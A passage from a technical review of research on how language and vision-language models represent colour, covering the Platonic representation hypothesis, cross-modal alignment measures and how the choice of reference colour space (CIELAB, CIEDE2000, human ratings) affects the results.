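Results in other languages are harder to interpret. The models shared 22 terms in Chinese and 13 in Spanish, but only six each in French, Japanese and Korean. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute this to uneven training data. However, a word counts as shared only if every model uses it, which can exclude even very common words. The French list, for example, lacks *vert*, although green was the most frequent colour in the French answers.

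### Visual training and 4,442 concepts

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly what visual training adds to a model's knowledge of concepts. They compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, and two models trained on text and images, GPT-4 and Gemini. The ratings covered 18 dimensions, including how pleasant a concept is, how easily people can imagine it, and how much they experience it through sight, smell or hand movements.

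All four models agreed with people less on sensory and motor dimensions than on the others. To examine the effect of visual training, Xu and colleagues calculated how much each visually trained model improved on its text-only counterpart in each dimension. They then compared the improvement with how closely the dimension was related to vision in the human ratings. Relatedness to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

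GPT-4's correlation with people on concreteness was 0.93, compared with 0.71 for GPT-3.5. On emotional arousal, which is much less related to vision, both models scored 0.64. GPT-4 had plenty of room to improve on arousal but didn't, which is evidence against the idea that it was better at everything.

But the models differ in more than visual training, and their developers have not published enough detail to separate the effects of these differences. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Images may have helped GPT-4, but text and other improvements in training can apparently produce a similar result.

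The study bears only indirectly on colour because its visual ratings measure how much people experience something by seeing it. "Strawberry" and "lime" could receive the same high rating, although one is red and the other green. A model could therefore predict every rating without representing any colour relations. Marjieh and colleagues did test colour relations and found no special gain for colour in GPT-4.

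### Does language pull colours towards their names?

The evidence that joint training draws colours towards named categories is weak. The ring of hues is consistent with this idea, but also with ordinary perceptual differences between hues. In Akbarinia's study, CLIP's colour categories were more human-like than those of networks trained on images alone, but CLIP was also trained on many more images.

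A comparison of encoders offers little further support. On Igali and Shamoi's measure of how compact COLIBRI's colour categories are, the five encoders trained on captions averaged 0.137 and the two trained on labelled images averaged 0.125. The intervals for individual encoders were wide and overlapped. Training on object labels, which need not mention colour, therefore produced almost equally compact categories.

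Joint training might instead change the layout of colour words. *Color Me Correctly* (2025) reports that distances between the eleven basic colour terms in text embeddings for image generation have an average correlation of 0.924 with CIELAB distances. This is far above the correlations for BERT, but the studies used different words and methods. Some image generators use text encoders trained without images, so the high correlation alone doesn't show that joint training improved the layout.

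The evidence lacks a comparison of the same model before and after joint training. PaliGemma2 could have provided one for colour words, but Loyola and colleagues' alignment scores do not include it. GPT-4 Vision's judgments of colour patches closely matched people's, but there is no version of the model without language training to compare them with.

Researchers could use images to test whether captions pull colours towards named categories. They would choose pairs of colours with equal perceptual differences, half sharing a name and half with different names. If captions have this effect, training on them should shrink the distances between colours that share a name relative to those that don't. Russian captions would make the test stricter because Russian has two basic words for blue. An encoder trained on them should separate darker and lighter blues more than one trained on the same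 pictures with English captions. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

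## The theory that co-occurrence gives text and images the same colour layout

Text-only language models and some vision encoders trained without text both arrange colours partly as people do. Huh and colleagues propose a general explanation, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks with different data and training objectives are converging on the same statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows. Huh and colleagues use colour as their test case on real data.

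Huh and colleagues expect models' representations to converge more with scale. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. These reasons explain why models would agree but don't explain what they would agree on, so Huh and colleagues use how often things occur together to explain that.

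### From co-occurrence to similarity

The world can be modelled as a sequence of events, such as the appearance of a particular colour. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), the baseline in the 2021 study of colour words, applies to pairs of events as well as pairs of words. If red and orange each have a probability of 0.1, they would occur together by chance with a probability of 0.01. If they actually occur together with a probability of 0.04, their PMI is ln(0.04/0.01) = 1.39. If blue also has a probability of 0.1, but occurs together with red with a probability of only 0.005, the PMI of red and blue is ln(0.005/0.01) = −0.69.

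A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell genuine pairs of neighbouring events from random pairs. Its similarities approach PMI for the following reasons:

1. Half the training pairs are genuine neighbours, and half are two events drawn independently.
2. The pair (a, b) turns up among the genuine pairs with probability P(a,b), and among the random ones with probability P(a)P(b). The odds that it is genuine are therefore P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b)), or 4 to 1 for red and orange.
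3. The best score the network can give a pair is the logarithm of these odds, which is the PMI.
4. The network computes the score as the inner product of the two embeddings, f(a)·f(b). Training therefore pushes f(a)·f(b) towards PMI(a,b).

If the share of genuine pairs isn't one half, every score shifts by the same constant c, so the order of the similarities stays the same. With one genuine pair in ten, c is ln(1/9), or −2.20.

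To carry this result from one modality to another, Huh and colleagues assume that observations are bijective: each event produces exactly one observation, and each observation comes from exactly one event. Pixel values and words are then just two sets of labels for the same events. If a certain red always appears as one pixel value and always as the word "red", and the same goes for orange, the two words occur together exactly as often as the two pixel values. An image learner f and a text learner g must then satisfy

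f(a)·f(b) − c = PMI(a,b) = g(a)·g(b) − c′.

The two learners arrive at the same table of similarities, apart from a constant, without ever exchanging data.

The proof has a gap for colour. Inner products can't reproduce every table of numbers, but Huh and colleagues show that they can reproduce the PMI table if the world is "smooth enough". Their proof requires that no two different events occur together more often than chance. Red and orange break this condition in the example above, and the argument depends on similar colours occurring together more often than chance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an exact solution may still exist for colours, though the proof doesn't guarantee one. The derivation also covers only contrastive learners. For masked language models such as RoBERTa, which they used in the colour study, Huh and colleagues rely on related results by others.

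### A colour map from neighbouring pixels

For images, Huh and colleagues computed PMI directly, without a neural network. From CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they sampled 300,000 pixel colours that lay within four pixels of one another. They sorted the colours into the cells of a grid in RGB space and counted how often each pair of cells occurred together. They defined the dissimilarity of two colours as the highest PMI of any pair minus the PMI of those two colours. If the highest PMI were 1.39, the dissimilarity would be 0 for red and orange and 2.08 for red and blue.

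They then used multidimensional scaling to turn the table into a three-dimensional map, keeping the best of 1,000 fits. They fitted this map to CIELAB in the same way as the maps of 20 colour words from RoBERTa and a contrastive version of RoBERTa.

Huh and colleagues conclude from the resemblance of the maps that either kind of co-occurrence recovers "roughly the *same* perceptual representation". Unfortunately, they published no scores, although the procedure that rotates the maps minimises the remaining squared error and so yields a measure of fit. Without a score, readers can't tell whether the maps reproduce more than clusters and a rough order of hues, or whether the map from pixels fits CIELAB better than the maps from words.

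The map from pixels may also reflect little about how colours occur together in the world. Colour changes gradually across most surfaces, so neighbouring pixels tend to have similar RGB values. Shrinking a photograph makes them more similar by blending colours at edges, so a pixel between a red car and a white wall becomes pink. A cell of the RGB grid will therefore occur most often with the cells next to it, and the PMI table will recover the layout of RGB space. Huh and colleagues say that sorting the colours into cells removes any bias from RGB distances. The calculation then doesn't use the coordinates, but neighbouring cells can still be identified because they occur together most often in smooth images.

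RGB distances already partly match human judgments, so a map that recovers RGB will broadly resemble CIELAB whatever the photographs show. Huh and colleagues could check this by scoring the map against both RGB and CIELAB, or by repeating the procedure with false-colour images in which one channel records infrared light. If the new map followed the false colours, the original map's resemblance to human perception would come from the camera.

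### One word for many colours

The assumption of one observation per event fails for colour words, because the text side of the experiment has only 20 words for all the shades that people can tell apart. Merging shades under one word loses information. In an invented example, lime, emerald and red each have a probability of 0.1. Lime occurs with red with a probability of 0.02, which gives a PMI of 0.69, and emerald occurs with red with a probability of 0.005, which gives −0.69. If writers call both greens "green", the word has a probability of 0.2 and occurs with "red" with a probability of 0.025, so its PMI with "red" is ln(0.025/0.02) = 0.22. A text learner has only this value to reproduce, and can't recover from it either of the two values that an image learner has to reproduce.

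Longer descriptions such as "lime green" restore some of the difference, but people also don't mention colours together in proportion to how often they see them together. For example, English has the fixed phrase "black and white", so these words presumably have a high PMI, although the colours lie at opposite ends of the lightness axis in CIELAB. A model that learned from text and equated similarity with PMI would place them close together.

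Huh and colleagues concede that their argument strictly holds only for bijective observations, and that otherwise the information the two inputs share limits how closely their representations can align. For example, they note that touch could convey the shapes in a scene but not its colours. In a preliminary test, longer captions brought language models closer to vision models, which is consistent with this limit. They leave open whether the limit matters in practice. It probably does for colour, because a small vocabulary leaves out the fine distances between shades.

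### Circles from symmetrical text

A newer theory explains how text alone could produce a hue circle, without assuming that text and images record the same events. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a close relative of PMI:

M(a,b) = [P(a,b) − P(a)P(b)] / ½[P(a,b) + P(a)P(b)].

For the first pair of colours above, M is 1.20 and PMI is 1.39; for the second, M is −0.67 and PMI is −0.69. Earlier work had shown that simple word-embedding models learn the main eigenvectors of the table of M values. Karkada and colleagues ask what these eigenvectors look like if how often two words occur together depends only on the distance between them on some scale. For example, January and February would then occur together about as often as June and July.

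For a scale that closes into a circle, the answer is a set of waves. Applied to hues, a word at angle θ on the colour wheel would have the embedding

(A₁ cos θ, A₁ sin θ, A₂ cos 2θ, A₂ sin 2θ, …).

The first two numbers trace a circle. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the later waves get steadily smaller. For example, if co-occurrence falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over half the wheel, A₂ is about half of A₁. The smaller waves bend the circle through further dimensions, much as the ring of hues bent in the vision-language models.

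The months of the year fit this theory well. Both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and larger language models arrange them in a circle. The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed the co-occurrences between months from the statistics. The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" varies with the season, and months that appear near the same seasonal words end up close together. Colour words could work in the same way. "Red" and "orange" could end up close together without appearing in the same sentence, if both appear near words for fire, fruit and sunsets.

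The theory has not yet been worked out for colour. Karkada and colleagues suggest it might explain the colour wheel, but their experiments deal with time and place. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the mathematics to other symmetries and test it on months, musical chords and stars. They replaced the co-occurrence of each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart, and these averages explained 87% of the variation. The same calculation for hue words would show whether the theory applies to them at all.

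The figure for colour may well be lower, for three reasons. Fixed phrases such as "white wine" distort the statistics of some words, and people name warm colours more precisely than cool ones. Black, white, grey and brown also have no place on a wheel of pure hues.

Perfect symmetry would also make it harder to explain how unsupervised alignment identified most of the 93 colours from GPT-4's ratings, because no method can identify evenly spaced hues on a circle from their distances alone. Symmetry can account for the order of the hues, but identifying them must depend on departures from symmetry, along with lightness and vividness. The theory explains the least about those departures, which are the most specifically human part of the colour layout.

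### How closely text and image models agree

Most tests of whether models in general converge as the Platonic hypothesis predicts use photographs and captions instead of colours. The usual measure is mutual nearest neighbours. For each photograph, researchers use a vision model to find the k most similar photographs and a language model to find the k captions most similar to its caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all photographs.

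Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia with k = 10. The score rose as language models improved, but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that text and image models really do differ, at least in fine detail. In a small collection, two models may pick the same nearest neighbour because the collection contains nothing more similar. When the collection was enlarged from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for one pair of text and image models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs from the same modality kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62. Agreement between text and images held steady only when the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, to 1% of its size. At that scale the measure registers broad categories, and Koepke and colleagues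 say that overlapping internet data would be expected to produce this kind of agreement.

This changes how to read the calibration study by Gröger and colleagues, which corrected similarity scores for the size of the networks and the choice of the best layer. After these corrections, there was little evidence of agreement in overall layout, but there was still agreement on near neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is still a coarse measure, so both results may concern the same broad categories.

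The choice of measure matters for the same reason as in the colour studies. On a set of labelled photographs with long captions, Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured with CKA, which a few large directions dominate, but only 51–58% when measured with RSA. Longer captions increased agreement up to about 100 to 250 words and then made little difference.

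Captions that never mention colour are a problem for this theory. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of two photographs captioned as a small bird on a branch. The captions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, but the photographs have a cosine similarity of −0.06. Over a large set of captioned photographs, the typical gap between a vision model's similarities and a text model's was 3.3 times the gap between two text models. The gap between two vision models was only 1.3 times as large as that between two text models. Gideoni and colleagues attribute the mismatch to images and text containing different information, and conclude that larger models won't remove it. This is plausible for short captions, but it goes further than their data, since captions can be written to describe more of the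 picture.

Other results are more favourable to the hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the trend of more capable models aligning better with vision models, when capability is judged by reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend with better captions. Across 21 language models, general knowledge correlated with alignment to a vision model at 0.66 for careful human descriptions, against 0.46 for Wikipedia captions. Shortening the careful descriptions to a tenth of their length only reduced the correlation to 0.59. The best pairs of text and vision models had alignment scores above 0.3, still well below the roughly 0.5 for models of the same modality. Herbst and colleagues also measured alignment using ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so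 their results don't resolve the objection about fine detail.

Murphy and Brostow (2026) present evidence for this theory in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they found the direction inside a model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Using 1,446 words, they fitted a rotation from a text-only model's directions to those of a vision-language model. They then rotated the difference between "elephant" and "dog", which had not been used in the fit, and added it to the vision-language model's internal representation of a dog photograph. The model reported an elephant. The method also worked with image classifiers that had never processed text.

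A rotation preserves distances and angles, so its success implies that the two sets of directions have roughly the same shape. But the models may not have learned this shape from the world independently, because the classifiers were trained to sort photographs into classes that people had chosen and named. The cross-modal tests also concerned objects, which differ far more than neighbouring shades do. Testing the method on "red" and "orange" would show whether it can transfer a small difference in colour.

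These studies support the idea that models share broad categories, but give little reason to expect them to share fine distances. The colour results fit this pattern, since many models show clusters and hue order but few show a close match in distances.

### Text as a record of human sight

Even a perfect match between text and images would be weaker evidence for the Platonic hypothesis than it seems. When two instruments that work in different ways give the same reading, that is evidence that the reading reflects the world. Text and photographs are not independent, because most people who write about colours can see them and so describe the output of human vision. Huh and colleagues allow for this in their diagram, where a description can derive from the image instead of directly from the world.

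Photographs depend on human vision too, because cameras record light in three channels designed for human viewers. If two lights look identical to people, writers won't give them different names, and an ordinary camera will record them as nearly the same colour. A text model and an image model could therefore learn exactly the same colour layout because human vision shaped the data used to train both.

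A model that learned from the colour codes and colour science on the web got the human layout fairly directly, so it doesn't need to reconstruct it from co-occurrence. Text by people blind from birth would not solve the problem, because they learn colour words from sighted people.

Text-only models may also agree with one another because they learn from much the same text and so pick up the same naming habits, such as using "dark" for both greens and reds. Loyola and colleagues interpret their multilingual results this way, as a common geometry of colour language that is only weakly perceptual.

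The best evidence that text reflects how people see colour, rather than the structure of the world itself, comes from comparing GPT-4 with people who have typical colour vision and people with red-green colour blindness. Both groups live in the same world, so their ratings should have agreed if the world alone determined the colour layout. But unsupervised alignment matched few colours between the two groups' ratings, and even fewer between the colour-blind group's ratings and GPT-4's. GPT-4 reproduced the layout of typical viewers, who presumably wrote most of its training text.

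### Natural abstractions and human receptors

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most of the detail in a physical system doesn't matter at a distance. A gas has countless molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on other things. Wentworth's hypothesis is that most systems have short summaries like this, that everyday human concepts largely correspond to them, and that very different learners will therefore arrive at the same concepts.

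Surface reflectance, the share of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength, is a plausible summary of this kind for colour. Many learners might find it useful to track, because it stays much the same when the lighting changes and helps to distinguish ripe fruit from unripe and rust from clean metal. But reflectance is a curve over all wavelengths, while human colour vision reduces the light from a surface to three numbers, and which differences between curves it preserves depends on the receptors.

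The distance between two lights in an observer's colour space depends on the observer's receptors. In a simplified example, an observer has two receptors, one with sensitivities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to green, yellow and red light, and the other with sensitivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. One unit of pure yellow light produces responses of 0.5 and 0.7. Half a unit of green mixed with half a unit of red produces the same responses, since (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5 and (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. The observer can't tell the two lights apart, so the distance between them is zero. A third receptor that responded only to yellow would give 1 for the first light and 0 for the second, so the distance between the same two lights would no longer be zero.

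The hue circle depends on human vision, because people judge the two ends of the spectrum to be more alike than their wavelengths suggest, as in Ekman's data. Nothing in the physics of light alone would lead a learner to join the ends, though a learner might join them if the surfaces it encountered reflected light at both.

Colour would support the natural abstraction hypothesis only if learners with different receptors converged on the same layout. One could test this by training a vision encoder, without captions or human labels, on hyperspectral images, which record dozens of narrow wavelength bands instead of three broad channels. If it placed surfaces at distances like those that people report, the layout would reflect something about surfaces and lighting. If it separated colours that people confuse and did not join the ends of the spectrum into a circle, the human layout would be a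 product of human eyes. None of the colour studies described so far tests this, because their models take either text or three-channel images as input.

Even if the hypothesis failed for distances between colours, it could still hold for coarser concepts such as colour categories. Speakers of 110 languages tend to centre their colour categories on similar colours, and object-recognition networks trained without colour words divide hues in similar places to people. But human vision could explain both similarities, since the speakers all have human eyes and the networks learned from photographs made for human eyes.

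## How the choice of reference colour space changes the result

Colour science has no agreed table of how different every pair of colours looks, though most of these experiments treat the human layout as known. According to *Categorical colour geometry*, matching experiments can compare differences in the same direction, such as a short and a long step from grey towards red, but not differences in different directions, such as a step towards green and a step towards blue. A colour space that gives distances for both must rely on further evidence or assumptions, and a model can match one such space better than another.

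### From light to CIELAB coordinates

An instrument measures how much power a light has at each wavelength. Multiplying these values by three standard curves from matching experiments, and adding up the products, gives the tristimulus values X, Y and Z. For the purest red on a standard (sRGB) screen, their ratios to the reference white are 0.434, 0.213 and 0.018, and the cube roots of these are 0.757, 0.597 and 0.261. The CIELAB formulas then give:

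- L = 116 × 0.597 − 16 ≈ 53
- a = 500 × (0.757 − 0.597) ≈ 80
- b = 200 × (0.597 − 0.261) ≈ 67

The cube root spreads out the dark end of the scale. A grey surface that reflects 18% as much light as white gets an L of about 50, halfway between black and white.

*An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* (Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues, 2026) traces CIELAB to two lines of work. One began with David MacAdam, whose observers repeatedly matched lights by mixing primaries. Their errors formed ellipses that varied in size and direction across the colour diagram, and later researchers looked for coordinates that would turn the ellipses into circles. In the other, researchers tried to space the Munsell samples evenly.

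In *Proximity matters* (2022), the psychologist Brainard explains that the resulting formula was meant to predict how easily people can tell two similar colours apart. Manufacturers use it to decide whether a reproduced colour is close enough to the original.

### Revisions of the distance formula

CIELAB does even this job only roughly, because a unit of distance means less among vivid colours than among greys. Colour scientists responded by keeping the coordinates and revising the distance formula. The current standard, CIEDE2000, splits a difference into lightness (ΔL), vividness (ΔC) and hue (ΔH), computed from slightly adjusted coordinates:

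ΔE₀₀ = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R (ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)].

The divisors depend on where the two colours lie, and R corrects an error in the blues. The divisor for vividness is S_C = 1 + 0.045C, where C is the colours' average distance from the grey axis. A vividness difference of 10 counts as nearly 10 near the grey axis but only 10/5.5 = 1.8 where C is 100.

Recent measurements support the 1994 and 2000 revisions of the CIELAB colour-difference formula. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) had eight people pick the odd one out of three coloured shapes in about 12,000 trials each. They used half the trials to fit a model of the smallest difference each person could detect around any colour of one brightness, and the other half confirmed its predictions. Thresholds were smallest near grey and grew with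 distance from it. They tended to be largest when the colours differed in vividness. Contours of equal distance in the original formula bore little resemblance to these thresholds, while those from the revisions came much closer.

Koenderink and colleagues tested somewhat larger steps. Their eight observers adjusted a colour until it looked clearly different from one of 35 reference colours, which took about ten times the smallest detectable change. CIEDE2000 predicted well where these steps would be large or small, with a rank correlation of 0.91. It predicted the direction of the steps less well, and around the greys the region of similar colours it predicted was about a third the size of the observers'.

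### Three colours, four sets of distances

The distances between a screen's three primaries show how much the choice of colour space can matter. In RGB, each primary has one value at 255 and two at 0, so every pair is 255√2 ≈ 361 apart. On the HSV hue wheel, every pair is 120 degrees apart. In CIELAB, red lies at (53, 80, 67), green at (88, −86, 83) and blue at (32, 79, −108). The straight-line distance from red to green is √(34.5² + 166.3² + 16.0²) ≈ 171, and the other distances in the table are calculated the same way.

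| Pair | RGB | HSV hue | CIELAB, straight line | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–green | 361 | 120° | 171 | 87 |
| red–blue | 361 | 120° | 176 | 53 |
| green–blue | 361 | 120° | 259 | 83 |

Among red, green and blue, the distance between red and green is the shortest by the original CIELAB formula and the longest by its successor. The two formulas agree on only one of the three comparisons, that blue is closer to red than to green. Kendall's coefficient between them is therefore (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. They would surely agree far better over a full set of colours, since these three are extreme. Neither formula was fitted to differences this large, so neither ranking is very reliable.

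Two studies that both name CIELAB as their reference may use different formulas for colour distance. Abdou and colleagues chose CMC, a revision of the original CIELAB formula, and Kawakita and colleagues chose CIEDE2000.

### Large differences

Colour words usually stand for colours that look very different, so using CIELAB to compare them goes well beyond its original purpose. Brainard considers this use reasonable given current knowledge but warns that it "is not secure". This use assumes that a large difference is the sum of the small differences along the shortest path between two colours.

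Roxana Bujack and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 with shades of grey. As Brainard describes the experiment, participants saw a reference grey and two others and judged which of the two was more similar to it. If differences add up, three greys A, B and C in order of lightness should satisfy

d(A,C) = d(A,B) + d(B,C).

The judgments did not follow this rule. A model that compressed large distances predicted held-out judgments substantially better than a model in which distances added up. Bujack and colleagues call this effect diminishing returns, meaning that a large colour difference looks smaller than the sum of the smaller differences within it. This counts against flat spaces such as CIELAB and against every Riemannian space, where the scale may vary from place to place but lengths along a shortest path still add up.

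Brainard raises two caveats. Bujack and colleagues assumed that the shortest path between two greys runs through other greys, which is plausible but untested. They also pooled answers from many people online, so the data might break the rule even if each person's judgments did not.

In a statement from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bujack suggested that a function that shortens long distances might be enough to repair the usual colour spaces, though she could not yet prove it. Stark, Turton and Bujack tested this in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (2025). Their 755 participants judged colours on two lines of constant lightness, one from green to pink and the other from blue to orange. Both lines showed diminishing returns, so telling a difference of 50 from one of 60, say, was harder than telling 10 from 20. However, the curve fitted to one line predicted answers on the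 other less well than that line's own curve did.

This second result matters more for the model studies than the first. If the same curve applied everywhere, the order of distances would not change, and neither would rank correlations. But suppose the formula puts one pair of colours 60 apart and another 50 apart, and people perceive 60% of the first difference and 80% of the second. The perceived differences are then 36 and 40, so the order is reversed.

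Stark and colleagues also found signs that CIEDE2000 works better for duller colours. The chips in the standard naming chart are as vivid as possible, so model studies tend to use the formula where it is probably weakest. In *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space*, Bujack, Stark and colleagues (2025) have since defined hue, saturation and lightness without assuming that distances add up, but there still seems to be no ready-made table of large colour differences.

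### A similarity function that levels off

Abdou and colleagues allowed for some of this with their similarity function, exp(−0.001 × ΔE²), which Regier, Kay and Khetarpal had suggested in 2007. The function comes from research on categorisation and captures diminishing returns only in part. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a dissimilarity of 0.10 for colours 10 units apart, 0.33 for 20, 0.80 for 40 and almost 1 for 80. The dissimilarity levels off between 40 and 80, as it should, but it more than triples between 10 and 20. Two steps of 10 therefore add up to less than one step of 20, whereas Bujack and colleagues found that small steps add up to more than the whole difference.

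The squared distance causes this, whereas an exponential of the plain distance levels off from the start. Rank correlations are the same with either function, but kernel alignment (CKA) and unsupervised alignment could give different results.

### What probes and correlations register

A linear probe can rotate, shift and stretch an embedding space, so reference spaces that differ only in these ways are equally easy for it to fit. The conversion from RGB to CIELAB, however, is nonlinear. Suppose a model stored exact RGB values, and a researcher trained an unpenalised linear probe to predict CIELAB coordinates from them, using only black, red, green and blue. The probe would fit those four colours perfectly. But white is the sum of the three primaries in RGB, so the probe would place it at the sum of their CIELAB positions, with L = 173, a = 73 and b = 43. That is about 112 units from white's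 correct position at (100, 0, 0).

A probe fitted to many colours would spread such errors across them and could still explain much of the variance. A good score against CIELAB is therefore weak evidence of perceptual structure unless it clearly exceeds the score for raw RGB values.

Stretching an axis of a colour space can change an RSA score even when a probe can undo it. If a model stored CIELAB coordinates with lightness tripled, a probe could recover the originals perfectly. But the red–green distance would grow from 171 to 197, while the red–blue distance would grow only from 176 to 186. Red–green would become the larger of the two, so the rank correlation with CIELAB would no longer be perfect.

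The reference also limits how high a model that reproduces human judgements can score. In Kawakita and colleagues' data, CIELAB distances correlated with typical viewers' ratings at 0.71 and matched only 4.3% of the colours. A model that reproduced those ratings exactly would therefore score 0.71 against CIELAB. GPT-4 scored 0.77 against the ratings, higher than a model that reproduced CIELAB exactly would.

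A middling score leaves even more open. If a model correlates with CIELAB at r, its correlation with the ratings can in principle lie anywhere within

0.71r ± √[(1 − r²)(1 − 0.71²)].

For r = 0.5, the range is −0.25 to 0.96. Most models presumably lie well inside it, but the CIELAB score alone isn't enough to tell where.

### References used so far

The studies described in earlier sections compared models with several kinds of reference.

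| Reference | Studies | What a close match can mean |
|---|---|---|
| CIELAB | Abdou and colleagues; Huh and colleagues; Loyola and colleagues | The broad layout resembles perception; large distances remain doubtful |
| JzAzBz | Nadler and colleagues | Much the same, for a newer formula that agreed with most people on 73% of comparisons |
| Ratings of 14 spectral colours | Marjieh and colleagues | Hues have human-like similarities; duller colours remain untested |
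| Ratings of 93 colours | Kawakita and colleagues | Distances resemble those of an average viewer |
| Colour names for Munsell chips | Akbarinia; Gomez-Villa and colleagues | Category boundaries fall in human places; distances within categories remain untested |
| Fuzzy categories (COLIBRI) | Igali and Shamoi | Similar colours stay together; distant pairs are mostly tied |
| HSV hue wheel | Savietto and colleagues | Hues are in the right order; their spacing is hard to interpret |
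| RGB values | Xu and Chung | Names lead to roughly the right screen colour |

The hue wheel is the least suitable reference for spacing, as the bunched greens in the vision-language models showed. The wheel places the three screen primaries 120 degrees apart, but their hue angles in CIELAB are about 40, 136 and 306 degrees, which leaves gaps of 96, 170 and 94 degrees.

Few studies score the same model against more than one reference. Kawakita and colleagues did so for the GPT models, and GPT-4's ratings correlated more closely than GPT-3.5's with typical viewers, with CIELAB and with RGB. In Igali and Shamoi's comparison with COLIBRI on the shaded spheres, controlling for CIEDE2000 moved SigLIP-2-large from seventh place to third and CLIP-base from fourth to seventh. The ranking of the middle group therefore depends on which aspect of human colour organisation is measured.

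### Whose colour space

Human ratings avoid the errors of a formula, but averaging them hides differences between people. Differences in overall sensitivity don't affect a rank correlation, because if one person needs twice as large a colour difference as another everywhere, their layouts still have the same shape. Among Koenderink and colleagues' observers, the size of a clearly visible step varied by a factor of about four, but the observers still agreed on where in colour space the steps were larger or smaller, with a median correlation of 0.82 between pairs. Hong and colleagues also found differences in shape. Their participants' thresholds were most alike near grey and varied more in both size and direction further out.

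In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers (2025) collected similarity judgments of 58 colours and built a separate three-dimensional map for each participant. A participant's own map predicted their remaining judgments better than CIELAB or other participants' maps did. The maps fell into two groups, one where colours formed more distinct categories and one where they varied more continuously.

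If the two groups are real, an average may describe neither. Suppose people in the first group rate the difference between a blue and a green as 6 out of 7 because the colours fall in separate categories, and people in the second rate it as 2. If the groups are the same size, the average is 4. A model that matched the average perfectly would arrange colours in a way that no person does, yet it would score higher than a model that closely matched one group. Comparing a model with individuals would show whether it differs from them more than they differ from one another.

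*Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* (2024) reports that colour categories affect judgments more as the differences between colours grow. CIELAB contains no categories, which is another reason to doubt it for large colour differences. Ratings of these differences could therefore also vary with the rater's language. Russian speakers, who have two basic words for blue, might rate a dark and a light blue as further apart than English speakers do. None of the similarity studies described here compares models with raters from several language communities, so the human reference is in practice an average of particular groups of people.

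### A formula or people

There are reasonable arguments for using CIELAB as a common reference space. It covers any colour, is easy to apply, and produces the same result in every laboratory that uses the same reference white and distance formula. It also avoids a bias that can affect human ratings. Ratings from English speakers could agree with a model trained on English text partly because both reflect English colour categories, but CIELAB contains no colour words and so can't have that bias.

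CIELAB's errors are also small compared with those of some models. For normally distributed data, the correlation of 0.71 between CIELAB and human judgements corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of about 0.5. BERT's best score in context was 0.26. The two studies used different colours, so the comparison is rough, but CIELAB's errors are unlikely to explain all of BERT's disagreement with it.

The opposing view is that claims about human perception should be tested against human judgments, because CIELAB only predicts those judgments, and does so badly for large colour differences. But ratings bunch together at the top of the scale, contain noise, and exist for few colours. Researchers can measure the noise by comparing one half of the participants with the other, and reduce the bunching by asking which of two differences is larger, as Bujack and colleagues did.

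Whether CIELAB is an adequate reference depends on the grade of match being tested. It is adequate for showing that a model groups red with orange or puts hues in order, because any sensible reference would give the same result. Tests of distance correspondence and identification need human judgments, because their results depend on the comparisons where references disagree.

A finding would be robust to the choice of reference if it held against straight-line CIELAB distance, CIEDE2000 and human ratings of the same colours. A stricter method would compare pairs of colour distances and count only the comparisons that all three references order in the same way. For the screen primaries, at most one of the three comparisons would count, because the two formulas disagree on the other two. Eighteen colour words give 153 distances and 11,628 comparisons, which should leave plenty to test. The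 study would also need to report how well the references agree with one another, and how well individual people's ratings agree with the average, so that readers could tell a model's errors from errors in the references.

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 meets the first of these conditions fairly well, though the test used RGB instead of straight-line CIELAB distance. BERT's lead of 0.03 over fastText has been tested with only one distance formula. The evidence for CLIP and the evidence for masked autoencoders still come from comparisons with different references.

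## Whether matching colour structure amounts to grounding

GPT-4's similarity ratings were detailed enough to pair 85 of 93 colours with the right human counterparts. Whether GPT-4 therefore knows what "red" refers to depends on what such knowledge requires, and researchers disagree about that. Three claims about a person or a model are easy to run together:

- Structure: it has the relations among colours, such as that orange lies between red and yellow.
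- Application: it can name the colour of a sample, or pick out a sample that fits a colour word.
- Experience: seeing red is like something for it.

Most of the experiments described so far test structure. The naming experiments test application, using pixels or colour codes as the samples, but none of the experiments tests experience.

### Words that lead only to other words

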